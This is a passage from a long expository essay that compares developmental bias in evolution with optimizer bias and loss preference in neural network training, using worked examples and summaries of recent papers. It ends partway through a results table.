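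Uller's own summary of that paper uses the example of an environment where high temperature and acidity tend to occur together. Selection favours organisms that cope with both, and over many generations the genes that regulate the two kinds of tolerance become connected. Random mutations in this network then tend to change both tolerances at once, in combinations that were useful in the past. This requires no foresight, because the network reflects conditions that the organism's ancestors met repeatedly.

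Such a link can help or hinder adaptation. Suppose that heat tolerance and acid tolerance each have a heritable variance of 1, and that their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.8. In the standard equation for selection on two traits, each trait's change per generation is its own variance times the selection on it, plus the covariance times the selection on the other trait. Let selection on each trait have a strength of 0.1. If the water becomes warmer and more acidic, heat tolerance increases by 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18. If the water becomes warmer but less acidic, and acid tolerance is now a disadvantage, heat tolerance increases by only 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02.

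| Change in the water | Gain in heat tolerance if the traits are linked | Gain if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer and more acidic | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Warmer and less acidic | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The same bias nearly doubles the speed of adaptation in one case and cuts it to a fifth in the other. Uller concludes that developmental biases help as long as new environments resemble old ones in structure, which they often do. These biases help least in a catastrophe, when survival may require a combination that development has seldom produced.

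Biases also resist selection more strongly in some traits than in others. Arthur and Falkenberg describe two sets of experiments from Paul Brakefield's group on the eyespots of the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. The researchers used selection to change the relative sizes of the eyespots against the usual pattern, but failed when they tried to change the colour composition of different eyespots independently. A biologist who had only seen eyespots vary together in nature could not have told which of the two patterns selection could change.

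Developmental bias can closely match how traits evolve over long periods. Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, estimated this bias in insect wings. One way to estimate it is to compare an insect's left and right wings. They have the same genes and nearly the same surroundings, so most differences between them come from accidents of development. The estimated bias predicted how wings differ among individuals, how mutations change them, and how they diverged over about 60 million years.

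Rohner and Berger think this challenges the usual reading that such a match shows only that constraints have limited adaptation. Selection may instead have shaped development so that wings vary mostly in useful ways. Either history could produce the match, so we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of the direction came from development.

### The objection to "bias"

Salazar-Ciudad argues in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* that "bias" has a similar fault to "constraint", although it sounds more neutral. In statistics, a bias is a systematic difference between an observed value and an expected one. A kitchen scale that shows 50 grams when empty is biased because everyone agrees it should show zero. A biologist who calls the distribution of forms biased also needs an expected distribution, but hardly anyone says what it is.

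Salazar-Ciudad finds the baseline in the theory the critics were attacking. If selection alone determines the direction of evolution, then form must be able to vary in every direction with equal probability, which is the isotropic expectation. If it cannot, a population may not evolve towards the form selection favours most, because no suitable variants arise. Breeding experiments on single traits can hide this problem. Limbs may respond equally readily to selection for length and for thinness, even if development cannot make a limb that is both very long and very thin.

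No developmental process could satisfy the expectation. An animal's form is the arrangement of its cells, so changing the form requires cells in different places to move differently. Cells can do this in only a few ways, including dividing, growing, contracting, dying, sticking together and releasing substances. Without development there would be no form at all, so there is no default variation for development to restrict.

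Salazar-Ciudad illustrates this with a computer model of a flat sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal that spreads through the sheet and becomes weaker with distance. The other cells contract at their upper ends in proportion to the signal, which makes the sheet curve, most strongly near the edge. As a rough approximation, the curvature at distance x from the edge is

A × e^(−x/L)

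where A is the curvature at the edge and L is the distance over which the effect fades. Mutations that change the strength of the cells' interactions can alter A or L, so the sheet can become more or less curved overall, or its curvature can fade more or less quickly. If a row of 100 cells could bend by a different amount at every cell, it would have 100 independent ways to vary, but these mutations provide only two.

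They cannot make the curvature increase at a distance from the edge. That would require a considerably different network of interactions, and probably many mutations to rewire it. Salazar-Ciudad expects the same of any reasonably complex developmental process. We therefore have no reason to expect every imaginable form, and it makes no sense to blame development for the missing ones. Biologists should describe development by the variation it makes possible.

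Part of this argument depends on Salazar-Ciudad's wording of the 1985 definition as a bias "imposed on the distribution of phenotypic variation". This suggests that the distribution exists first and development then distorts it. The original wording, a bias "on the production" of variants, fits the view that development generates the variation, but it also leaves the baseline unstated.

### Choosing another baseline

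The claim that no embryo could vary equally in all directions is convincing, but equal variation can still be a useful reference point, just as physicists measure temperature from absolute zero although no object can be cooled to it. Population geneticists also still assume equal variation, so saying that development departs from it corrects a theory in current use. Cai, Melo and Des Marais (2025), in *Disentangling variational bias*, consider this kind of assumption dominant in the field and point to Fisher's geometric model, in which mutations are equally likely to move an organism in any direction.

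A more serious difficulty is that the isotropic baseline, in which all forms are equally likely, depends on which measurements the biologist uses as the axes of the morphospace. Suppose that circular shells have radii between 1 and 3 centimetres. If every radius is equally likely, half the shells have a radius below 2 centimetres. If every area is equally likely, only 37.5 per cent do. A set of shells spread evenly by radius would therefore appear unbiased to a biologist who measures radius but biased to one who measures area.

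One way to avoid this problem is to compare two developmental systems. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller recount how Alberch and Emily Gale did this with frogs and salamanders. They treated the limb buds of embryos with a chemical that stops cells from dividing, which left fewer cells to form digits. Frogs tended to lose the first toe, whereas salamanders lost the fourth and fifth, on the opposite side of the foot. Frog and salamander species that lost toes during evolution show the same difference.

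Alberch and Gale's explanation was that the last digits to form are the first to disappear, and that frogs and salamanders form their digits in different orders. Compared with salamanders, frogs are biased towards losing the first toe. We can say this without assuming that all toes should be equally easy to lose.

Galis and colleagues disputed the explanation, arguing that digits usually disappear in evolution because the embryo destroys a rudiment that has already formed. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that Alberch and Gale wanted to explain why the two groups lose different toes, and that a late-forming rudiment may stop growing because it has too few cells. Their reply preserves the comparison between the groups. The experiment shows what happens when cells are scarce, but it does not prove that scarcity caused the losses in evolution.

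Frogs and salamanders differ in many other ways, so *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* offers a cleaner comparison. The researchers built two artificial gene circuits in the bacterium *E. coli* that produced the same pattern, a stripe of gene activity, through different regulatory mechanisms. When the circuits mutated, they produced different new patterns. Since both started from the same phenotype, the difference must come from their mechanisms. A similar comparison is possible with two optimizers that train the same network on the same loss.

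Using one system as the baseline for another shows that the two differ, but not that either is the biased one, since salamanders are just as biased relative to frogs. The comparison also cannot reveal a restriction that both share, as they would if neither frogs nor salamanders could grow two bones in the upper limb.

Geometry and physics can provide a baseline for such shared restrictions. Salazar-Ciudad accepts Raup's coiled shells as an example, but on the grounds that Raup's model describes how shells develop. On that reading, development can produce the missing shells, so developmental constraint cannot explain their absence. The model can also be read more modestly, as a description of the shells that growth by coiling permits. A particular snail may lack the genes or tissues to make some of them, as in the invented three-gene example. Geometry then gives a good reason to ask why a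 form is missing, and developmental constraint may explain it.

Researchers can also set the baseline among genotypes, as Dingle and colleagues did when they made every RNA sequence of a given length equally likely. The list of sequences does not depend on how anyone measures the resulting shapes. Cai and colleagues use a similar scheme to separate two kinds of bias. Mutation bias makes some genotypes arise more often than others. Developmental bias comes from how genotypes lead to phenotypes, and would remain even if all mutations were equally common.

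The distinction is hard to apply to real animals. Researchers usually let mutations accumulate in small populations under very weak selection and then measure how the animals vary, but the result combines both biases. Cai and colleagues suggest adding studies of genetically identical individuals, like the inbred medaka. They also warn that biases can evolve, and that nobody knows how long researchers can safely treat them as constant.

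Measuring existing variation is no substitute for measuring the variation that new mutations produce. In one population of the fruit fly *Drosophila serrata*, new mutations produced more restricted variation than was already present. Cai and colleagues take this to mean that selection can break up patterns that mutation imposes, although biologists usually expect selection for a stable form to strengthen the links between traits.

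### What the concept is for

Whether the concept needs a baseline depends partly on what biologists want from it. Brigandt argues that it has mainly served to set a research agenda. In the 1980s it gave palaeontologists, morphologists and developmentally minded evolutionary biologists the common problem of explaining why some variants arise more readily than others. They could work on that problem without agreeing on what unbiased development would look like.

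Brigandt does not expect developmental constraint to explain much by itself. Brigandt compares evolvability to the "dormitive virtue" that a doctor in a Molière play uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep, which is only another name for its power to do so. The comparison extends to constraint, because Brigandt considers constraint and evolvability two aspects of the same phenomenon. Saying that centipedes have odd numbers of leg pairs because of a developmental constraint explains similarly little. The explanation comes from the double units in the embryo.

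This defends the concept's past usefulness well, but Salazar-Ciudad objects to the agenda as well as the definition. Asking whether development constrains evolution made sense when many biologists ignored development. Now that most accept its importance, Salazar-Ciudad would rather ask how different kinds of development lead to different variation. For example, the researchers who changed the relative sizes of butterfly eyespots interpreted their success as an absence of developmental constraints. Salazar-Ciudad points out that development had produced the variants they selected, so development also helps explain their success.

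Brigandt could accept most of this, since the agenda he describes already included explaining what development makes possible. Unlike an agenda, a claim that a particular bias is strong requires a measurement against some baseline, whether that is another species, a physical model or a set of equally likely genotypes.

Salazar-Ciudad prefers the term "variational properties", meaning the forms a developmental mechanism produces when the environment changes or when mutations alter the strength of its interactions. Mutations that rewire the interactions count as creating a different mechanism. Unlike evolvability, which many biologists define as the capacity to generate adaptive variation, variational properties do not depend on which forms are useful at the time.

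Cai and colleagues similarly use "variational constraint" for limits and biases in how traits vary. They mention "mechanistic constraints" only in passing, together with chemical and thermodynamic limits on how organisms obtain resources. In *E. coli*, such limits lead to a trade-off between fast growth and high growth per unit of food. A variational term thus describes a pattern among variants, while a mechanistic term refers to the mechanism that causes a limit.

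The 1985 definition requires both a bias among variants and a cause in the developmental system. Separating the two is useful when biologists have evidence for only one. Measurements of insect wings can show which shapes arise most easily before anyone knows how the wing's cells produce them. Conversely, a biologist may understand how one signal makes cells contract without being able to predict how the whole organ will vary.

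Teeth are among the few organs whose pattern of variation researchers have begun to connect with its cause in development. Salazar-Ciudad and Jernvall built a computer model of tooth development from interactions between genes and cells, and it reproduced the variation of teeth in a natural population. If such models become accurate enough, biologists could predict all the forms that a developmental mechanism should produce and compare them with those in nature. They would still need an expected distribution, but it would come from development, and selection or drift would explain departures from it. A much narrower range in nature, for example, would point to strong selection or to drift. Salazar-Ciudad cautions that biologists do not yet understand development well enough for most such comparisons.

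## Optimizer bias and loss preference in neural network training

Neural network training is easier to analyse than embryonic development, because we specify the loss, the optimizer and the network before training begins. If the network has only two parameters, we can work out by hand where training ends and why.

Loss preference is the ranking of solutions by the training loss alone, including any penalty written into it. Optimizer bias is the tendency of an optimizer to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. Architecture bias is the tendency of a network design to give some functions a larger share of parameter space than others, before any training. Researchers usually call optimizer bias "implicit bias" or "implicit regularization", and often use these terms for effects of the architecture too.

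### Three optimizers on one loss

Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. The loss is

L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

It is zero for every pair of parameters on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the loss ranks all these pairs equally. The slope of the loss is always twice as steep for w₂ as for w₁. From a start at (0, 0), three optimizers use this information differently:

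- Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its slope. It moves in the direction (1, 2) and ends at (1, 2).
- Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the steepest slope, which is always w₂. It ends at (0, 2.5).
- Sign descent ignores how steep the slopes are and changes both parameters by the same amount. It ends at (5/3, 5/3).

Sign descent with a fixed step size would keep jumping back and forth across the line. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) analyses a similar regression problem and proves that the error goes to zero if the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum is infinite.

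The table gives the size of each solution in three norms. L1 is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, L2 is the Euclidean length of the parameter vector, and L∞ is the largest absolute value of any parameter.

| Optimizer | End point | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
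| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Each optimizer finds the solution that is smallest in a different norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes these optimizers as forms of steepest descent. Each step goes in the direction that lowers the loss most for a step of a given size, and the optimizers differ in the norm they use to measure that size.

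This match does not hold in general. With several training examples, gradient descent on a linear model still ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its start, because every step is a combination of the training inputs. But Gunasekar and colleagues give a problem with two examples in which steepest descent in another norm does not reach the smallest solution in that norm, even with extremely small steps. The result also depends on the starting point. From (3, 0), gradient descent ends at (3.4, 0.8), the point on the line nearest its start but not the smallest solution.

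### The same solution from the loss

Adding a small penalty, 0.005(w₁² + w₂²), to the loss puts its minimum at (0.998, 1.996), close to the point that gradient descent found without the penalty. With suitable step sizes, all three optimizers converge to this minimum. As in the earlier example with a penalty, parameters close to (1, 2) can therefore result from either the loss or gradient descent from zero.

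Training can take a long time to reach the solution with the lowest loss. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent halves the error on the training example at every step, but it moves along the line much more slowly because only the weak penalty drives that movement. Halving the remaining distance takes about 700 steps. A run that starts at (3, 0) and stops after 50 steps ends at about (3.28, 0.85), even though another solution has a lower loss.

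### How the architecture comes in

Suppose the designer builds the same model but makes each weight the square of a parameter, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². If we draw u₁ uniformly at random between −1 and 1, w₁ is below 0.25 half the time. If we instead draw w₁ itself uniformly between 0 and 1, it is below 0.25 a quarter of the time. The squared design therefore gives small weights a larger share of parameter space even before training. As with shells measured by radius or by area, that share depends on which quantity we draw uniformly.

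The new design also changes which solution gradient descent reaches. The slope for u₂ is 2u₂ times the slope for w₂, so a parameter that is already larger grows faster. If both weights start at 0.0001, gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (0.016, 2.492), almost the same solution that coordinate descent found in the original design. This preference is an optimizer bias because it arises during training, but it depends on the architecture. Gunasekar and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network computes a matrix as the product of two others. The same matrices give zero loss as when the matrix is trained directly, but gradient descent on the two factors tends to find different ones.

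### Rewriting an optimizer's bias as a loss

Some optimizer biases can be expressed as an extra term in the loss. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, did this for the effect of step size in gradient descent. They compared its separate steps with the smooth path that would follow the slope continuously. A step of size η goes straight ahead, whereas the smooth path bends as the slope changes. The steps stay closer to the smooth path on a modified loss:

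L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Here ∇L is the gradient and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of its squared components. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. In time η, the smooth path on L moves by about −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, while one step of gradient descent moves by −η∇L. The extra term removes this difference because H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖².

We can check this on the loss L = w²/2, whose gradient is w. With step size η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. The smooth path on L multiplies it by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048. The modified loss is 0.525w², and its smooth path multiplies w by e^(−0.105), or 0.9003. Halving the step size reduces the error by a factor of about four on the original loss and eight on the modified one.

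The extra term penalizes steep slopes, but it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The modified loss is therefore still the same at all zero-loss solutions, and the term can affect the outcome only by changing the path. The path stays the same in the line example because ‖∇L‖² equals 10L, which makes the modified loss a constant multiple of L with the same direction of steepest descent. Gradient descent ends at (1, 2) because of the direction of its gradients, which the extra term does not explain.

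Step size affects which solution gradient descent reaches in Barrett and Dherin's two-parameter example. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the loss is zero wherever ab = 1. Infinitely small steps would keep a² − b² constant, but a step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error, ab − 1. With an error of 1, a step size of 0.1 reduces the difference by 1 per cent and a step size of 0.3 reduces it by 9 per cent. Larger steps therefore tend to lead to solutions in which a and b are more nearly equal and a² + b² is smaller. Barrett and Dherin found the same pattern in simulations, but their approximation holds only for moderate step sizes, and they could not calculate the upper limit for networks in general.

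Later work extended the method to training on random batches of data, in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), and to momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well. In the common form of momentum, a gradient's influence is multiplied by a number β at every later step. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, show that this is close to plain gradient descent with a larger step size, η/(1 − β), on the loss

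L + ηβ/(2(1 − β)²) × ‖∇L‖²

With β = 0.9, the effective step size is 10η and the coefficient of the extra term is 45η. Barrett and Dherin's formula gives a coefficient of 2.5η for steps of size 10η without momentum, so momentum adds 18 times that amount.

An extra term can also rank zero-loss solutions if training keeps moving among them. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies this for Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Random errors in the training labels keep the parameters moving even after the loss is minimal. Where Adam can then settle depends on the sum, over all parameters, of the square root of the loss's curvature in that parameter's direction. Adam can settle only where small moves among the minima don't change this sum to first order.

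### Biases that no norm captures

One can always invent a penalty that fits a single run, such as the squared distance from its endpoint. A useful penalty has to predict the outcome for new data or new starting points. Researchers long hoped that some norm would make such predictions for neural networks, as the L2 norm does for gradient descent from zero on a linear model.

Some networks compute a matrix as a product of other matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on such networks finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values if it starts near zero and takes tiny steps. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) raised the possibility that no simple norm,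 such as this sum, could describe the optimizer's bias.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed it with a 2×2 matrix. The training data specify three entries, w₁₂ = 1, w₂₁ = 1 and w₂₂ = 0, and leave w₁₁ free. A penalty on any norm would keep w₁₁ bounded, and a penalty on any of the most common norms would make it zero.

Gradient descent can instead drive w₁₁ towards infinity. Razin and Cohen proved that if the steps are infinitely small and the layers start suitably balanced, the matrix's determinant, w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁, never changes sign. With ordinary random starts, it is positive half the time. In those cases, w₁₁w₂₂ must stay greater than w₁₂w₂₁ while w₁₂ and w₂₁ approach 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0. When w₂₂ has fallen to 0.01, w₁₁ has to be above about 100. As the loss goes to zero, w₁₁ grows without limit, and so does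 every norm of the matrix.

Meanwhile, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1. Both singular values are 1 when w₁₁ is 0, but they are about 100 and 0.01 when w₁₁ is 100. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that a tendency towards low rank describes the bias better than any norm.

The result does not depend on the third entry being exactly zero. If it is 0.01, a run with a positive determinant ends with w₁₁ at 100 or more, far from the value that minimizes the usual norms. But the proof rules out only norms and closely related functions. It does not rule out a penalty on rank or cover starts with a negative determinant.

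### What Adam and Muon favour

Much recent theory concerns classification, where the usual losses approach zero only as the parameters grow without limit. Researchers therefore study the direction in which the parameters grow. They divide the parameters by their norm and calculate the margin, the lowest score any training example gets for its correct class. The direction with the largest margin depends on the norm. For a single example with inputs (1, 2), this direction is (1, 2) for L2, (0, 1) for L1 and (1, 1) for L∞, the same as in the line example.

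Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that steepest descent on a linear classifier finds the largest margin in the norm that defines the descent. Unlike their results for regression, this holds for any number of examples and any starting point, as long as the steps are not too large. This left open what happens with the optimizers and networks that people now use.

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. This resembles sign descent. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and makes all the nonzero singular values of each update equal.

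In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the margin results to a class of multilayer networks. They proved that gradient descent with momentum favours a large L2 margin, Adam a large L∞ margin, and Muon a large margin in a norm based on the largest singular value. The solutions meet the local conditions for a maximum, but another solution may have a larger margin. The proofs assume that the direction of the parameters converges and that the step size shrinks quickly enough.

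*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) points out that a margin in parameter space does not reveal which features a network has learned or how complicated its decisions are. More recent results show that even the choice of margin can depend on details of training.

Adam's bias depends on how the step size changes during training. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, considered step sizes proportional to t^a, where t is the training time. For a three-layer network, Adam favours the L∞ margin if a is below about −0.67, but not if a is above about −0.17, which includes a constant step size (a = 0). Between these values, they proved an L∞ bias only under an extra condition on the gradients.

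With a constant or slowly shrinking step size, the loss falls so fast that Adam's averages of squared gradients still reflect the large gradients from early in training. The averages for different parameters then shrink at the same rate, so the ratios between them stop changing. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step scale for each parameter.

In the line example, suppose these scales made w₁ move twice as far for a given slope. Gradient descent would then move in the direction (1, 1) and end at (5/3, 5/3). That point has the smallest value of w₁²/2 + w₂² on the line, so a penalty does describe this run. A run with a different early history would produce other scales and require a different penalty.

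Gronich and Vardi asked whether a single penalty could work for all datasets and starting points. For linear networks with one unit per layer, they proved that only a constant penalty could, and a constant penalty expresses no preference. For wider linear networks, they ruled out every nonconstant convex penalty, including the square of any norm. A nonconvex penalty might still work for the wider networks.

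The number of examples used in each step also affects an optimizer's bias. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained linear classifiers on data in which all the inputs of an example have the same absolute size, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam favours the L∞ margin if it uses the whole dataset at every step. If it uses one example at a time, the squared gradients are equal for all parameters, so Adam scales all their updates equally and reaches the largest L2 margin. Signum, which takes the sign of an average of gradients, favours the L∞ margin for any batch size if the average gives enough weight to past gradients.

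The margin Muon favours depends on how the program computes the update. Making the singular values exactly equal is slow for large matrices, so the usual version approximates this by applying a polynomial five times. It first divides the matrix by its norm plus 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on linear classifiers this version favours the same margin as gradient descent if the step size is small enough.

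This happens because the gradient keeps shrinking while the constant does not. Once the gradient is tiny, Muon in effect divides it by a fixed number and the polynomial multiplies it by another, so the update is a fixed multiple of the gradient. In one of their examples, the training input is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The exact version of Muon gives the two corresponding parameters equal values, while gradient descent makes the first twice as large as the second.

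This theorem describes what happens when training continues indefinitely. Five applications of the polynomial multiply very small singular values by about 485. By that estimate, the update becomes proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's size is below roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Many real runs stop long before gradients get that small, so the exact version may describe them better. Most of the theory of Adam leaves out a similar constant for the same reason.

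In regression, Muon's bias may be nearly the opposite of the low-rank tendency that Razin and Cohen found. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio report in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) that Muon can make the singular values of the solution more equal. Gradient descent with steps rescaled to the size of Muon's did not have this effect. Their main theorem applies to an idealized process that moves along the set of zero-loss solutions, and the data determine whether the singular values become more or less equal.

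### Weight decay in the loss or in the optimizer

Many designers use weight decay to keep parameters small. One form adds a squared penalty to the loss, so its effect is a loss preference. In the other form, decoupled weight decay, the optimizer calculates its usual step from the loss without a penalty and then shrinks every parameter by a small fraction. The effect of this form is an optimizer bias, because the shrinkage is not in the loss.

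Cattaneo and Shigida cite proofs that AdamW and the sign-based Lion, both with decoupled weight decay, solve a problem in which no parameter may exceed a fixed size. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) found in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with decoupled weight decay similarly limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

Sign descent shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose each step changes a parameter by η and also shrinks it by 0.1η times its value. At size 10, the parameter shrinks by as much as the sign step can add, so it cannot grow further. All three solutions in the table are well within this limit, so the limit does not determine which one training reaches.

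Once sign descent has reached the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the decay shrinks the larger parameter by more than the smaller one, while the sign steps push both back towards the line equally. With very small steps, the parameters therefore move along the line until they are equal, at (5/3, 5/3), wherever they started. If the designer instead adds a penalty of the same strength, 0.05(w₁² + w₂²), to the loss, sign descent ends at about (0.98, 1.96).

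## Experiments that separate the optimizer from the loss

A trained network may work well on new data because of its loss, its architecture or its optimizer. Researchers can calculate what each contributes in a network with two parameters, but in larger networks they have to change one and keep the others fixed. They can remove the optimizer by drawing parameters at random, replace it with another optimizer, or change the loss.

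### Drawing parameters at random

A method called guess and check lets researchers run something like Alberch's selection-free experiment on networks. They draw all the parameters at random, keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draw again. The training data still determine which networks are kept, but no optimizer is involved. If networks trained by gradient descent do better on new data than these, the optimizer may be the reason.

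Guess and check is slow. A network that labelled two-class examples at random, with equal odds for each class, would get all 16 examples right once in 65,536 attempts on average, and all 32 right once in about 4 billion.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) avoided this computation by estimating the results of random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. They repeated the training a million times on 10,000 images, stopping each run once the network classified all of them correctly.

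Mingard and colleagues tested every network on the same 100 new images and counted two networks as the same function if they labelled all 100 alike. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the results of both methods. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Adam and other variants of SGD gave similar results, as did a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that networks generalize mainly because of their architecture, and that the optimizer makes a smaller difference.

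In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled real networks by guess and check instead of approximating them. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Such a network can fit all its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the sampled networks did about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis: among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't.

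### Equal accuracy, unequal loss

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD "would perform much much better" if they did not group the networks by loss. But the grouping was reasonable, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, depends on how far the correct class's score is ahead of the others. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a lead of 5 gives 0.007, although both classifications are correct. Guess and check mostly finds networks with small leads, while SGD keeps lowering the loss. Comparing all the networks that fit the data, whatever their loss, therefore mixes optimizer bias with loss preference.

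Matching networks by loss is difficult because multiplying the last layer's weights by five turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 5, which changes the loss without changing any classification. Chiang and colleagues corrected for the size of the weights before comparing losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found two problems with this work. One was that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These large weights produce large scores, so once the network classifies all the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the original starting weights, SGD classified 83.6 per cent of new images correctly, close to the 82.8 per cent for guess and check. From the smaller starting weights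 that most people use, it reached 96.3 per cent. Smaller weights did not improve guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network leaves its classifications unchanged.

The other problem was the correction for weight size. Chiang and colleagues divided the scores by the Frobenius norm of each layer, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This norm can grow with width even if the layer's effect does not. A layer that passes on its inputs unchanged has a norm of 2 if there are 4 inputs and 10 if there are 100. Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of how fast the scores can change as the image changes. At a given loss, wider networks found by guess and check generalized better under the first correction and worse under the second. Since both teams studied similar networks and data, this disagreement comes from the correction and the starting weights, not from scale.

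Because the choice of measure matters so much, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on test accuracy alone. But test accuracy doesn't separate the optimizer's effect from the loss's, since part of SGD's 13.5-percentage-point lead may come from its lower loss. They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the data, but their test accuracy rose in almost every case. The loss could also explain this rise, because training continued to lower it.

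Peleg and Hein found better evidence of optimizer bias when they stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, at which point its losses covered about the same range as those of guess and check. Among networks with similar losses by their measure, those trained with SGD were still more accurate than those found by guess and check.

### Width, depth and the amount of data

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, using LeNet and two other designs with up to 32 training images. Making the networks wider improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. This reasoning works if the effects of SGD and architecture add up, but they may not, because the solution that gradient descent tends to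 find can depend on the architecture.

Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images and obtained weights that also fitted the smaller training sets and did well on new images. Training with SGD on the smaller sets alone did not produce such weights. A good solution can therefore exist even if the optimizer does not tend to reach it.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about width and depth for a simpler problem, recovering a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, such as some of its entries. For networks with certain activations, including linear networks, guess and check generalizes worse as width increases, until it does no better than ignoring the data. Roughly, random weights in a very wide linear network make the entries of the matrix almost independent, so the known entries give almost no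 information about the others. Gradient descent generalizes well on such problems.

Depth has the opposite effect. In linear networks whose overall scale is fixed, guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a matrix that stretches its inputs mainly in one direction, which suits a low-rank target. This need not contradict Peleg and Hein, who found that depth hurt performance with a few images but did not claim that it always does.

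The width result seems harder to reconcile with that of Mingard and colleagues, whose approximation assumes infinitely wide networks and still generalizes well. But their test digits resemble the training digits, whereas Alexander and colleagues tested only on measurements that did not overlap with the training measurements. A method can classify similar images well and still be useless for filling in unrelated entries of a matrix.

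A theorem by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, explains why random networks can generalize at all. It concerns networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d would explain the data. If we draw a larger network of width W and depth D at random from those that fit n examples, its error rate is at most about

wdWD / n

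up to constants and logarithmic factors. The large network can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways, so such imitations take up much of the available space. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. A weaker version of the bound holds even if some training labels are wrong. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error of random networks and does not imply that they do as well as trained ones.

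In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They studied networks whose weights could only be −1 or +1, with up to 600 training images from ten classes. Guess and check would have taken far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics, which took 645 hours for one run. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed for each combination shows how many networks have it.

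The table gives their results for the simplest of three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of pictures of clothing. For gradient descent, they used Adam with all the training images at every step. Random accuracy is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. The last column is the error rate of random networks divided by that of trained ones.

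| Data | Training images | Random accuracy (%) | Gradient descent accuracy (%) | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
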